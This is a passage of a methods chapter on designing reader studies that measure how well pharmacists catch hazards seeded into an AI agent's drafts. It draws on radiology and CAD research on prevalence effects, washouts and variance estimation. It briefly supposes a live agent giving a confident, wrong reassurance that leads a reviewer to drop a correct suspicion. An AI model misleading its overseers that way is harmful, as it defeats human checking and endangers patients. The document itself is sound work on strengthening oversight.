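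Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the regular screening work of 14 breast radiologists at a large teaching hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. The extra cancers raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours.

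The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in routine work and an average of 12% in the laboratory. The cancers missed in routine work were visible, because all six laboratory readers found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in routine work, though that difference could be due to chance.

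The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew that no patient depended on their answers, although Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have made them less careful. The 30% figure comes from only 50 readings, so its margin of error is about 13 points. The statistical test also did not account for the clustering of judgments by reader and case, so the difference is less certain than the reported significance suggests. A cleaner experiment would be hard to run. Radiologists would notice if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer, and a laboratory study with cancer in only 1% of cases would need thousands of normal mammograms.

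The rarity of each kind of fault may matter as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been unfamiliar or hard to see. Still, if an agent hides a hazard in one draft out of 100 and a quarter of those hazards are allergies, a pharmacist will meet a hidden allergy about once in 400 files, compared with once in 12 in the multi-reader study.

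### A stricter threshold or poorer judgment

Signal detection theory separates a change in how readily reviewers raise an alarm from a change in how well they tell faulty cases from sound ones. If people's suspicions about faulty and sound cases follow two bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90%). A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher threshold means that the reviewer demands more evidence.

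The pharmacists' d′ is 1.41. Suppose they keep that ability on the ward but tire of wasted phone calls and raise their threshold until they wrongly flag only 2% of the files without hazards. Their catch rate would fall from 55% to 26%. In 4,000 files, they would find 10 hidden hazards instead of 22 and raise 79 false alarms instead of 396.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared decisions on the same 758 Swedish mammograms in ordinary screening and in a later reading study. Half of the mammograms came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the later study, three other radiologists read the whole set without being told how many cancers it contained, then read it again at least six weeks later with an AI program's scores and markers. In every condition, two radiologists read each mammogram, and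 a discussion settled any that either had flagged.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, routine work | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, enriched set | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
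| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, enriched set with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | 0.20 |

Both groups of radiologists had a lower threshold on the enriched set, but their ability to discriminate looks better in the laboratory in the American study and worse in the Swedish one. The Swedish radiologists had no earlier mammograms, biopsy histories or reports of symptoms, which may explain many of their extra false alarms. The American difference could be due to chance. Estimates of d′ from a single pair of rates also depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption. The shift in threshold is therefore much better supported than any change in ability. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also think their radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and unconsciously adjusted.

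In the last two rows, AI seemed to lower the radiologists' catch rate on the enriched set by 6 points. But the researchers had set the program to raise about as many false alarms as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening, so it may have just moved unusually alert readers back toward their normal threshold. Compared with the 61% caught in the original screening, the 75% they caught with AI would look like a large gain. Enrichment can therefore distort the difference between two conditions as well as the rates themselves, and researchers running oversight studies can't assume that the distortion cancels out.

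In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues had 14 radiology readers look for three chest conditions, including lung nodules, at five levels of prevalence, and detected no effect of prevalence on the AUC. *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007), a reanalysis, found that readers gave higher suspicion scores when disease was rarer. The scores rose about equally for sick and healthy patients, which is why the AUC barely changed. Readers were therefore more lenient when disease was rare, which is the opposite of the usual prevalence effect.

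Feedback may explain the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then the share dropped without warning to 10% for the next 400. Once blue dots were rare, participants became less willing to call a dot blue if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more willing if they weren't. Their ability to tell the colors apart stayed about the same.

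Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and become more lenient, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter. This would fit Gur's results if his readers got no feedback, as is usual in such studies. It fits the Swedish results less well, and fingerprint examiners in another experiment showed no shift without feedback. On a ward, a doctor will tell pharmacists that an alarm was unnecessary, but they may never hear about a hazard they missed, so ordinary work probably makes them stricter.

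The threshold for raising an alarm explains only part of the effect. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that rarity also makes people give up searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. A pharmacist might open four pages of a file instead of nine, or look straight at the kidney result while thinking about something else. In either case, the pharmacist would miss the overdose, however willing they were to phone the doctor.

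### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is not to tell reviewers the error rate. This helps, but only for the first hour or two, because reviewers can work out the rate from the errors they find. Pharmacists who catch 55% of the hidden hazards, for example, will find about four in the first 20 files. The Swedish radiologists didn't know the share of cancers either, and they still flagged far more women than the original readers had.

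Researchers can also begin with a long run of correct output and place the first error after it. This is closer to the situation that worries hospitals, where a person checks good drafts for weeks and then meets a dangerous one. The run has to be long because an agent that errs in 5% of drafts still has a 36% chance of producing 20 good ones in a row, but less than a 1% chance of producing 100. Twenty clean files therefore give a pharmacist little reason to relax. Each pharmacist can meet a first error only once, so with twelve pharmacists and a catch rate of 55%, the margin of error is about 28 points. Different pharmacists should get different hazards as their first error, or the result will mostly reflect how hard one hazard is to find. Pharmacists are also tired and practiced by the end of a long run, so some of them should meet an error early for comparison.

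Researchers can learn more by randomly assigning reviewers to different error rates and measuring how much the catch rate changes. Six pharmacists could review files with an error rate of one in three, and six others could review files with a rate of one in ten. Both groups would see the same hidden hazards, but the second would also see extra error-free files. Suppose the first group catches 60% of the hazards and the second catches 50%. If the log-odds of a catch decrease linearly as the log-odds of an error decrease, the estimated catch rate at one error in 100 is 34%. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, since the step from one in ten to one in 100 is longer on this scale than the step the researchers measured.

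The slope would be very uncertain with so few people. If pharmacists' catch rates typically differ by 10 points from their average, chance differences between two groups of six give the 10-point gap a margin of error of about 11 points. Having every pharmacist work at both error rates would remove those differences, but habits may carry over from one session to the next. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with shapes instead of colors, people who had just finished a session with feedback stayed strict in the next session without it. A study with only twelve reviewers can flag a large effect by using two error rates, but it can't reliably correct for one.

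Reweighting is the easiest remedy because it needs no extra reviewing. Researchers combine the catch and false-alarm rates from the enriched study with the error rate in real work, as in the table at the start. This corrects the estimates of the share of flags that are right, the number of phone calls and the balance of costs and benefits. The real error rate has to be estimated separately, which for an agent could mean auditing its ordinary drafts. If that audit finds 1 error in 100 drafts, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, so the audit has to be large too.

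Reweighting cannot correct catch and false-alarm rates that would have been different on the ward. In the earlier example, it would give a forecast of 22 catches and 396 false alarms in 4,000 files, when pharmacists with a stricter threshold would produce 10 catches and 79 false alarms. Confidence scores partly correct this, because analysts can apply a stricter cut-off and estimate the catch rate at a false-alarm rate of 2%. But no cut-off can show which hazards a less watchful pharmacist would have missed by not opening a page, or how much more that pharmacist would have trusted the agent.

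| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed rate | Expectations in the first few files | Reviewers soon infer the rate |
| Long run of correct drafts | Shows how people handle the first error after a quiet period | One first error per reviewer |
| Two randomly assigned rates | Measures how behavior depends on the rate | Needs many reviewers, and the realistic rate lies outside the data |
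| Reweighting | Corrects the value of a flag and the expected workload | Leaves reviewers' behavior as it was in the study |

In a small study, an agent that is wrong in one case out of three is defensible if the aim is to compare two displays or find out which hazards people overlook. Such a study should routinely use confidence scores and reweighting. A hospital that wants to know how many hazards its pharmacists will catch next year needs the agent to make errors at close to the real rate. The most direct way to do that is to seed a few known cases into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did.

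### What to tell the reviewers

Announcing a rate changes how people work even when the cases stay the same. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes experiments by Reed and colleagues in which 22 radiologists examined sets of 30 chest X-rays. Each set had 15 abnormal images, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most. *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, by Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, reports that earlier studies of this kind found no difference in accuracy. But a chest X-ray is a single picture, and someone who halves their time on a long patient file could easily leave half of it unread.

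A false announcement, such as telling the pharmacists that the agent is almost always right, might bring their behavior closer to ordinary work. But it would mean lying to professionals whose cooperation the hospital needs afterwards, and it would stop working once they had found a few hazards. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) reports that deception can also work in the other direction, with people finding more rare targets when false feedback made them think they had missed more than they had. Lyu and colleagues point out that the false feedback also raised false alarms, and they doubt that misinformation would keep working for long.

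Honest but vague instructions are better. The participants who judged colored dots were told that some series might include many blue dots and others only a few. Researchers could tell pharmacists that the agent makes mistakes, that some were included deliberately, and that the share of faulty drafts differs from what they would see at work. If the hospital plans to tell its staff the agent's audited error rate, the researchers should also give that figure and explain that it doesn't apply to the study files. The wording should be the same in every condition, because otherwise the instructions might cause a difference between conditions.

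Practice files also shape what reviewers expect. Of the seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce the prevalence effect, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. A practice session full of hazards, with the answers revealed after each file, could therefore make the pharmacists more alert than their colleagues on the ward will be. The FDA recommends practice on representative cases from outside the test set. Most practice drafts should therefore be sound, unless the hospital plans to give all its staff the same hazard-filled training.

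The study should also hold the agent's wording fixed, because Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found that changing a CAD program's messages affected how well people detected cancer when it was rare. Warnings to stay alert probably have less effect. Wolfe told Scientific American, in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they respond to rarity.

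At the end of each session, researchers can ask the reviewers what share of the drafts they thought were faulty. A pharmacist who answers "about a third" has worked out the study's design, and one who answers "one in fifty" has probably missed most of the hazards. Asking halfway through the session would prompt the pharmacists to start counting.

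## Assigning reviewers to cases and conditions

After choosing the files and placing the errors, researchers must decide which pharmacist judges which file, in what order, and when the agent's draft appears on the screen. The timing of the draft matters most, because poor timing can hide the misses that an oversight study is meant to detect.

### When the reviewer sees the draft

In a sequential reading, the reviewer judges the case alone and records an answer, then sees the machine's output and can revise the answer. In a concurrent reading, the reviewer sees the output from the start. This produces no unaided answer, so researchers collect one in a separate session some weeks earlier or later. The gap, called a washout, gives the reviewer time to forget the case.

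In its 2022 guidance, the FDA bases the choice of study design on how people will use the product. It suggests a sequential design for programs that radiologists consult only after their own reading, and separate sessions for programs they can consult at any time.

The sequential design costs less because reviewers don't have to return for a second session. It is also more precise because two answers given minutes apart seldom differ for reasons unrelated to the machine. But the FDA worries that some of the gain may come from the extra time reviewers spend on each case. It also worries that reviewers may be careless in the unaided reading because they know help is coming, which would make the help look better than it is. As a remedy, the FDA suggests ending a random share of cases after the unaided reading and telling reviewers which ones only after they have answered.

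In *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection*, Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010) looked for such distortions in two CAD studies. The readers in each study worked unaided twice, once just before seeing the CAD marks and once in a separate session. In the larger study, 19 readers looked for polyps on 100 CT scans of the colon and, with CAD, identified 52.1% of the patients who had them.

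| Unaided comparison | Catch rate unaided | Gain with CAD | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before seeing the marks | 48.7% | 3.4 points | 1.5 to 5.4 |
| In a separate session | 46.6% | 5.5 points | 1.5 to 9.7 |

The readers did slightly better when they knew that help was coming, so the results did not support the concern that first readings would be careless. Obuchowski's team concluded that the two designs give similar estimates and that the sequential one can save time and money.

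That conclusion doesn't apply to oversight. Both rows use the same aided readings, which readers made right after a full unaided look at the scan. The study therefore can't show what happens when people have the machine's output from the start.

Suppose that pharmacists working alone find 24 of the 40 hidden hazards, but only 18 when they have the draft from the start, because a tidy list leads them to open fewer pages. A study with concurrent readings and a separate unaided session would show a loss of six hazards. In a sequential study, the pharmacists have already opened the pages and written down the hazards before the draft appears. One of them might delete a finding because the agent didn't list it, so the study would show a loss of perhaps one. If the rules forbid deletions, it can't show any loss. The FDA asks researchers to justify such rules by how people will really work. The pharmacists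 might also put less effort into the unaided reading and find only 20 hazards, then find no more with the draft. The study would record 20 hazards both before and after the draft and show no loss, even though the pharmacists would have found 24 working alone.

A sequential study is still right if the hospital's software will make pharmacists enter their own list before it shows them the agent's. If the agent's list will already be there when they open the file, the aided reading should be concurrent and the unaided one independent. Researchers who want to know which arrangement is safer can test both. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers judged the same colon scans unaided, with concurrent CAD and with CAD as a second reader, in random order and with at least a month between readings.

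### What people remember between sessions

Independent sessions avoid the problems of the sequential design, but readers' memory of a case from one session can affect how they read it in the next. The FDA calls this reading-order bias and lists it among six sources of bias in reader studies.

| Bias | How it could arise in the pharmacist study |
|---|---|
| Selection | All twelve pharmacists trained at the same hospital |
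| Spectrum | The files include no intensive-care patients, though the agent will draft lists for them |
| Imperfect reference standard | The expert panel overlooks a hazard and calls the file sound |
| Verification | The analysis covers only the files for which the panel could settle an answer |
| Reading order | A pharmacist recognizes a file and repeats last month's answer |
| Context | A third of the drafts hide a hazard, so the pharmacists become unusually suspicious |

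The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions to limit reading-order bias, and says that longer gaps may be advisable. Studies have often used shorter gaps. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) examined 68 published radiology experiments in which memory could have affected the result. The median gap was 14 days, and six experiments had none.

There is little research on how long people remember medical images. Haygood and colleagues cite one study in which readers had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days, and another in which a two-day gap was too short to prevent bias. Recognition of ordinary pictures drops sharply in the first month, but people may still recognize after a year the pictures they remembered after a month. However, *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, which covers studies of machine-learning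 aids, points out that clinicians' own standards may shift during a very long gap. It also notes that difficult cases are remembered longest, and these cases matter most in an oversight study.

The usual safeguard is counterbalancing, in which half the reviewers start with the machine's help and half without it, so that neither condition always comes second. Only 22 of the 68 experiments did this, and 14 used the same order for everyone. Researchers sometimes fix the order on purpose. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists always judged the scans unaided first and saw the program's predictions later the same week, because they might otherwise have remembered the predictions. This order keeps the predictions from influencing the unaided answers, but any benefit of seeing the scans a second time is then counted as a benefit of the program.

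Counterbalancing doesn't remove every effect of memory, either. Suppose the pharmacists truly catch 60% of the hidden hazards alone and 50% with the draft, and in the second session they remember one file in five and repeat their earlier answer. Those who start alone score 60%, then 52% with the draft. Those who start with the draft score 50%, then 58% alone. The averages are 59% alone and 51% with the draft, so the draft appears to lower the catch rate by 8 points instead of 10. Repeated answers shrink the difference equally in both orders, so averaging the two orders doesn't correct it. The first-session answers don't have this problem, so researchers should report them separately, even though they are fewer and noisier.

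Studies also lose participants during washouts. Baltay and colleagues enrolled 68 high-school students in their knee X-ray experiment and lost 17 of them during the 28-day gap. At that dropout rate, a three-session study would finish with about seven of its twelve pharmacists. Professionals with protected working time should drop out less often than high-school students, but recruiting two or three spares would be prudent.

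The only sure way to keep memory from affecting reviewers' judgments is never to show anyone the same case twice. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 159 radiologists each read 60 different chest X-ray cases, 15 under each of four conditions. This design works well with that many reviewers. With twelve pharmacists, differences between them and between the files would make the comparison less precise, and no pharmacist would have judged the same file under both conditions.

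### Fully crossed and split-plot layouts

The stroke study was fully crossed because all five readers judged every scan both ways. In a split-plot study, researchers divide the reviewers and the cases into groups, and each group of reviewers judges only its own group of cases. The table shows both layouts for the pharmacists, with two groups in the split-plot version.

| | Fully crossed: files 1–60 | Fully crossed: files 61–120 | Split-plot: files 1–60 | Split-plot: files 61–120 |
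|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists 1–6 | Alone and with draft | Alone and with draft | Alone and with draft | Not read |
| Pharmacists 7–12 | Alone and with draft | Alone and with draft | Not read | Alone and with draft |

The fully crossed layout gives the most precise estimates for a fixed set of cases. The split-plot layout halves each reviewer's work but loses some precision if the number of cases stays the same. Researchers should assign the cases to groups at random within each type of hazard, so that one group doesn't get most of the buried overdoses.

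*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes several other layouts, including one in which each reader works under only one condition. *Who Goes First?* (2022) used this layout to compare two ways of showing AI output to veterinary radiologists. It keeps habits formed under one condition from carrying over to the other, but it requires more readers because differences in skill between the two groups add to the uncertainty. In a worked example by Hillis and Schartz, 20 readers split between two conditions were needed to match eight who read the cases under both.

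### Order, practice and blinding

*AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, a reader study of emergency heart scans, shows a standard way to balance the order of aided and unaided readings. The researchers divided six readers into two groups with the same mix of experience, and the 119 cases into two halves. Each group read one half with the AI program's color maps and the other half without them. At least two weeks later, each group reread the cases with the conditions swapped, for a total of 1,428 readings (6 readers × 119 cases × 2 conditions). Each session had equal amounts of aided and unaided reading, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the software would affect both conditions about equally.

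The pharmacists need a slightly larger scheme because they judge each file three times, once with the draft and twice alone. The second judgment alone shows how often a pharmacist's answer changes without the agent's help. If three pharmacists share the same files, the researchers can divide the files into blocks A, B and C and rotate which block comes with drafts.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
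|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist 1 | A with drafts, B and C alone | B with drafts, A and C alone | C with drafts, A and B alone |
| Pharmacist 2 | B with drafts, A and C alone | C with drafts, A and B alone | A with drafts, B and C alone |
| Pharmacist 3 | C with drafts, A and B alone | A with drafts, B and C alone | B with drafts, A and C alone |

Statisticians call this a Latin square. In each session, every file comes with its draft once, and every pharmacist does the same amount of aided work. The order of files should also be random, and different for each pharmacist and session, so that the same files don't always fall at the end of the day. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every chest X-ray four times. The unaided reading always came before the aided one, and the order of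 cases was not randomized. Some of the apparent benefit of CAD in such a study could come from looking at the X-ray again.

If the pharmacists practice with the software before the first session, they won't have to learn it during the study. The FDA recommends explaining the device, the study procedure and the rating scale to readers. Many published studies skip such training or don't report it. Of the 51 reader studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, 31 described specific training.

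The pharmacists can't be blind to the condition, since they can see whether a draft is there. Researchers can still withhold the right answers, the share of faulty drafts and which drafts have been edited. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* went further. Its three radiologists believed the marks on the X-rays came from an AI program, but the researchers had placed them by hand to match the accuracy they had announced. The radiologists knew a camera was following their eyes, but not why, and they received no feedback on their answers in any session. The pharmacists should also agree not to discuss the files with one another, since they could easily do so if all twelve share a canteen for two months.

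### Recruiting people who resemble the workforce

Careful scheduling helps little if the reviewers differ from the people who will do the job. The FDA warns that a few readers from the same clinic, with similar training, may not represent everyone who will use a device. Small groups are still common. The 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed had a median of six readers, and 11 of them didn't describe the readers' experience.

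For the pharmacist study, researchers could draw at random from the staff lists of several hospitals, choosing newly qualified, mid-career and senior pharmacists in the proportions in which they will check drafts. They should include people who work nights and weekends, when one pharmacist may cover many wards. Volunteers are easier to recruit but may be unusually keen on AI or confident of beating it. Researchers should record how many people declined and why.

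Recruitment can fall short even with generous planning. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes VIPER, a set of five FDA mammography studies that each needed 20 readers. The organizers filled the 100 places with 42 people, many of whom took part in more than one study. They allowed this only if the person would see different cases each time. Hospitals with few pharmacists could reuse readers under the same rule.

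### What is different about agents

Radiology's washout periods come from experience with images that a reader may study for less than a minute. Checking an agent's work can take an hour or more, and the reviewer follows a story with names, reasons and surprises. A programmer who spent an afternoon finding out why a billing program ignored refunds will probably recognize the bug months later. Patient files fall somewhere between images and programs in how easily reviewers remember them.

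To measure how much people remember, researchers can show the pharmacists short summaries of some study files at the end of the last session, mixed with summaries of files they have never seen, and ask which they recognize. If the pharmacists pick out the old files much more often than they wrongly pick new ones, the four-week gap was too short. For tasks that take hours, it is safer to assume that people will remember the cases and to give each person each case only once.

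Feedback is harder to avoid with agents than with images. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed far more silent defects after seeing their first-round results. Even if the researchers give no results, the agent's output can show readers what they missed. In a sequential study, a pharmacist who overlooks a drug allergy and then finds it on the draft learns to check for allergies. After 50 files, the pharmacist's "unaided" readings reflect what the agent has taught. A live agent can teach even more directly, by admitting a mistake when the pharmacist questions it. Researchers can reduce this problem by hiding the drafts until the pharmacist has finished each session's unaided files, but only the first session's unaided answers are free of it.

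The biggest decision is whether reviewers see frozen output or work with a live agent. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot with three readers and 20 chest scans, used frozen drafts. The researchers wrote the draft reports in advance, put one to three errors into half of them, and asked readers to correct the text.

Researchers can't control when a live agent makes errors. If every pharmacist judges all 40 hazardous files once with frozen drafts, the study gives 480 chances to catch a hidden hazard. If the agent runs afresh each time and omits a hazard in 3% of runs, the same 480 readings give only about 14 chances, scattered over different files. Seeding an error into a live session doesn't fully solve this, because the agent may correct it when a pharmacist asks about the patient's kidneys.

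Frozen output also has a serious drawback because the pharmacists can't question the agent, which could raise or lower the catch rate. Asking "Did you check the doses against kidney function?" might expose the omission, but the agent might also give a confident, wrong reassurance that leads the pharmacist to drop a correct suspicion.

Frozen drafts are the better choice for the main comparison, because without them a study of this size would contain too few errors to measure anything. A smaller live study can test whether conversation changes the result. Each live session could start from a frozen draft that contains an error and continue freely. The researchers would save the whole conversation and record whether the agent's output still contained the error when the pharmacist made the final decision. They would also have to score the agent's final output separately for each pharmacist,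 because that output, and therefore the deference baseline, could differ between pharmacists.

The agent should be tested again after every update, and the old files may no longer be suitable. The FDA discourages testing a retrained program on cases from an earlier test because developers may have tuned the program to those cases. If developers must reuse cases, the FDA recommends drawing them at random from a larger, growing pool, limiting how often each case appears, and using new readers for every test. A hospital whose agent changes twice a year would need to keep adding files and recruiting new pharmacists.

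### A live agent in a reader study of genetic analysis

*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a multi-reader study with a live agent. The researchers built ClinGeX, which interprets patients' genetic data by combining 105 specialized procedures, such as searching a database or applying a guideline. They tested it on three tasks, each with its own hospital, 15 professionals and 45 cases.

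Participants worked under three conditions: with their normal resources and no AI, with those resources plus the general chatbot DeepSeek, or with those resources plus ClinGeX. Each person judged nine cases, three per condition, and never saw a case twice, so the study needed no washout period. Each case went to three people, one under each condition, and the order of conditions was random. No participant saw more than one case from the same rare-disease patient. The cancer cases came from published reports, so the researchers rewrote some details to keep the AI systems from finding the answers online.

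The table gives the number of correct conclusions out of 45 in each cell.

| Task | No AI | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a gene variant causes disease | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| Explaining a rare disease | 13 | 14 | 26 |
| Choosing the next step for a tumor | 14 | 9 | 29 |
| Total (of 135) | 37 (27%) | 30 (22%) | 78 (58%) |

ClinGeX roughly doubled the number of correct conclusions, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance in any of the three tasks. Participants estimated that the median time per variant fell from 60 minutes to 15. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have helped, and the slightly lower total with it could be due to chance.

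This is good evidence that the agent helps people, but it doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes. The researchers planted no errors. They report that ClinGeX alone matched the experts in 71.7% of cases, but that figure comes from a different set of 223 cases, so it can't serve as a deference baseline. Because the agent was live, each aided result also depends on what the participant asked and how the agent happened to answer. On the separate test set, repeated runs agreed 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. Three cases per condition are also too few to show which participants benefited. A person who got one right alone and two right with ClinGeX may have improved or may have drawn easier cases.

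### What the pharmacist study would cost

Six minutes per file gives the pharmacist time to name the hazard and state a confidence score. In the fully crossed version, each pharmacist reads all 120 files three times, which takes 3 × 120 × 6 = 2,160 minutes, or 36 hours. If four groups of three pharmacists split the files, so that each group reads a different 30, each pharmacist needs only 3 × 30 × 6 = 540 minutes, or 9 hours.

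| Layout | Files per pharmacist | Hidden hazards per pharmacist | Pharmacists per file | Hours per pharmacist | Hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 120 | 40 | 12 | 36 | 432 |
| Two groups of six | 60 | 20 | 6 | 18 | 216 |
| Four groups of three | 30 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 108 |

With four groups, each session takes three hours and fits into an afternoon. A fully crossed session takes twelve hours, so the pharmacists would have to spread it over several days. Every layout has two four-week washouts, so the last session starts at least eight weeks after the first ends.

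Gallas offers two rules of thumb. Each case should have at least three readers, to estimate how much readers differ, and each reader should have at least 20 cases of each kind, to estimate how well that reader performs. Four groups of three just meet the first rule, and a single dropout would break it. They fall well short of the second, because each pharmacist sees only 10 hidden hazards. Two groups of six meet both rules with half as many readings as the fully crossed study. If the hospital can spare its pharmacists for only nine hours each, the researchers can still use four groups to estimate the average catch rate, but they shouldn't use the results to judge individual pharmacists.

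## Analysing the results when both reviewers and cases vary

In the fully crossed version of the pharmacist study, twelve pharmacists each judge the same 40 hidden hazards with and without the agent's draft, which gives 480 pairs of answers. Suppose they catch 60% of the hazards alone and 45% with the draft, a fall of 15 percentage points. The hospital needs to know how different this fall might have been with other pharmacists and other files. That depends on how much the draft's effect varies between pharmacists and between files.

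### Deriving the standard error

Score each catch as 1 and each miss as 0, then subtract a pharmacist's score on a file without the draft from the score with it. The difference is −1 if the pharmacist catches the hazard only when working alone, +1 if only with the draft, and 0 if the result is the same both ways. The 480 differences average −0.15. For pharmacist j and file k, the difference has four parts:

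D_jk = δ + a_j + b_k + e_jk

Here δ is the draft's average effect across all the pharmacists and files that the study represents. The terms a_j and b_k are how far the effect on pharmacist j and the effect on file k depart from that average. Everything else goes into e_jk. For example, one pharmacist may always check for lithium because a patient once came to harm, and another may have been distracted when the file came up. The variances of a, b and e are s²_R, s²_C and s²_E.

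Averaging over r reviewers and n cases leaves δ unchanged and shrinks the other parts. The average of several independent quantities has the variance of one of them divided by their number, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The study averages r values of a, n values of b and rn values of e, so

variance of the mean difference = s²_R/r + s²_C/n + s²_E/(rn)

The reviewer term, s²_R/r, reflects chance variation in which pharmacists took part. If these twelve happen to trust the draft more than their colleagues do, giving them more files won't correct that. The case term, s²_C/n, reflects chance variation in which files the researchers picked. Some drafts mislead almost everyone, and recruiting more pharmacists to read the same drafts doesn't reduce this term. Only the last term shrinks with the total number of readings.

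For the invented study, r = 12 and n = 40.

| Source of variation | Variance | Divided by | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists (s²_R) | 0.01 | 12 | 0.00083 | 35% |
| Files (s²_C) | 0.04 | 40 | 0.00100 | 41% |
| Everything else (s²_E) | 0.2775 | 480 | 0.00058 | 24% |
| Total | | | 0.00241 | 100% |

The standard error is the square root of 0.00241, or 4.9 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true fall in the catch rate is probably between 5 and 25 points. An analyst who wrongly treats the 480 pairs as independent divides the sum of the three variances, 0.3275, by 480 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The interval then runs from 10 to 20 points, half as wide as it should be.

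The coding experiment had only six tasks. With six cases and the same case variance, the standard error would be at least √(0.04/6), or 8 points, no matter how many people took part.

Researchers can estimate the three variances from a spreadsheet with a row for each pharmacist and a column for each file. They need three mean squares, which are measures of spread from a standard analysis of variance. MS_R measures how much the row averages differ, MS_C how much the column averages differ, and MS_E how much variation remains after allowing for both. Then

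estimated variance = (MS_R + MS_C − MS_E)/(rn)

With the invented figures, the expected mean squares are 0.6775, 0.7575 and 0.2775, and (0.6775 + 0.7575 − 0.2775)/480 is again 0.00241. The analyst can do the same calculation for false alarms, using the 80 files without a hidden hazard. To compare the team with the deference baseline, the analyst subtracts the agent's own score on each file from each pharmacist's score with the draft.

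### Fixed and random reviewers and cases

An analysis treats reviewers or cases as random if it considers them a sample from a larger group, and as fixed if its conclusions apply only to the ones in the study. Treating pharmacists as fixed removes the reviewer term from the formula, and treating files as fixed removes the case term.

| Pharmacists | Files | Standard error | 95% interval for the fall | The conclusion covers |
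|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 4.9 points | 5 to 25 | Similar pharmacists and similar files |
| Fixed | Random | 4.0 points | 7 to 23 | These twelve pharmacists, with similar files |
| Random | Fixed | 3.8 points | 7 to 23 | Similar pharmacists, with these 40 files |

The narrower intervals are correct if the question is only about the pharmacists or files in the study. If the twelve pharmacists are the hospital's whole staff, the hospital could reasonably treat them as fixed, at least until someone leaves. Treating the files as fixed rarely makes sense for oversight, because the agent will keep drafting lists for new patients. It can make sense when researchers want to compare groups of people, such as junior and senior pharmacists, on one set of files.

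Whether readers and cases are treated as random also affects how many cases a study needs. In an example by Hillis and Schartz, a study with five readers needs 213 cases if both readers and cases are random, 166 if only the readers are, and 126 if only the cases are. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they would treat the readers as fixed and call the result a first step. They also say that papers too often fail to state which populations their conclusions cover.

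### The Obuchowski-Rockette method

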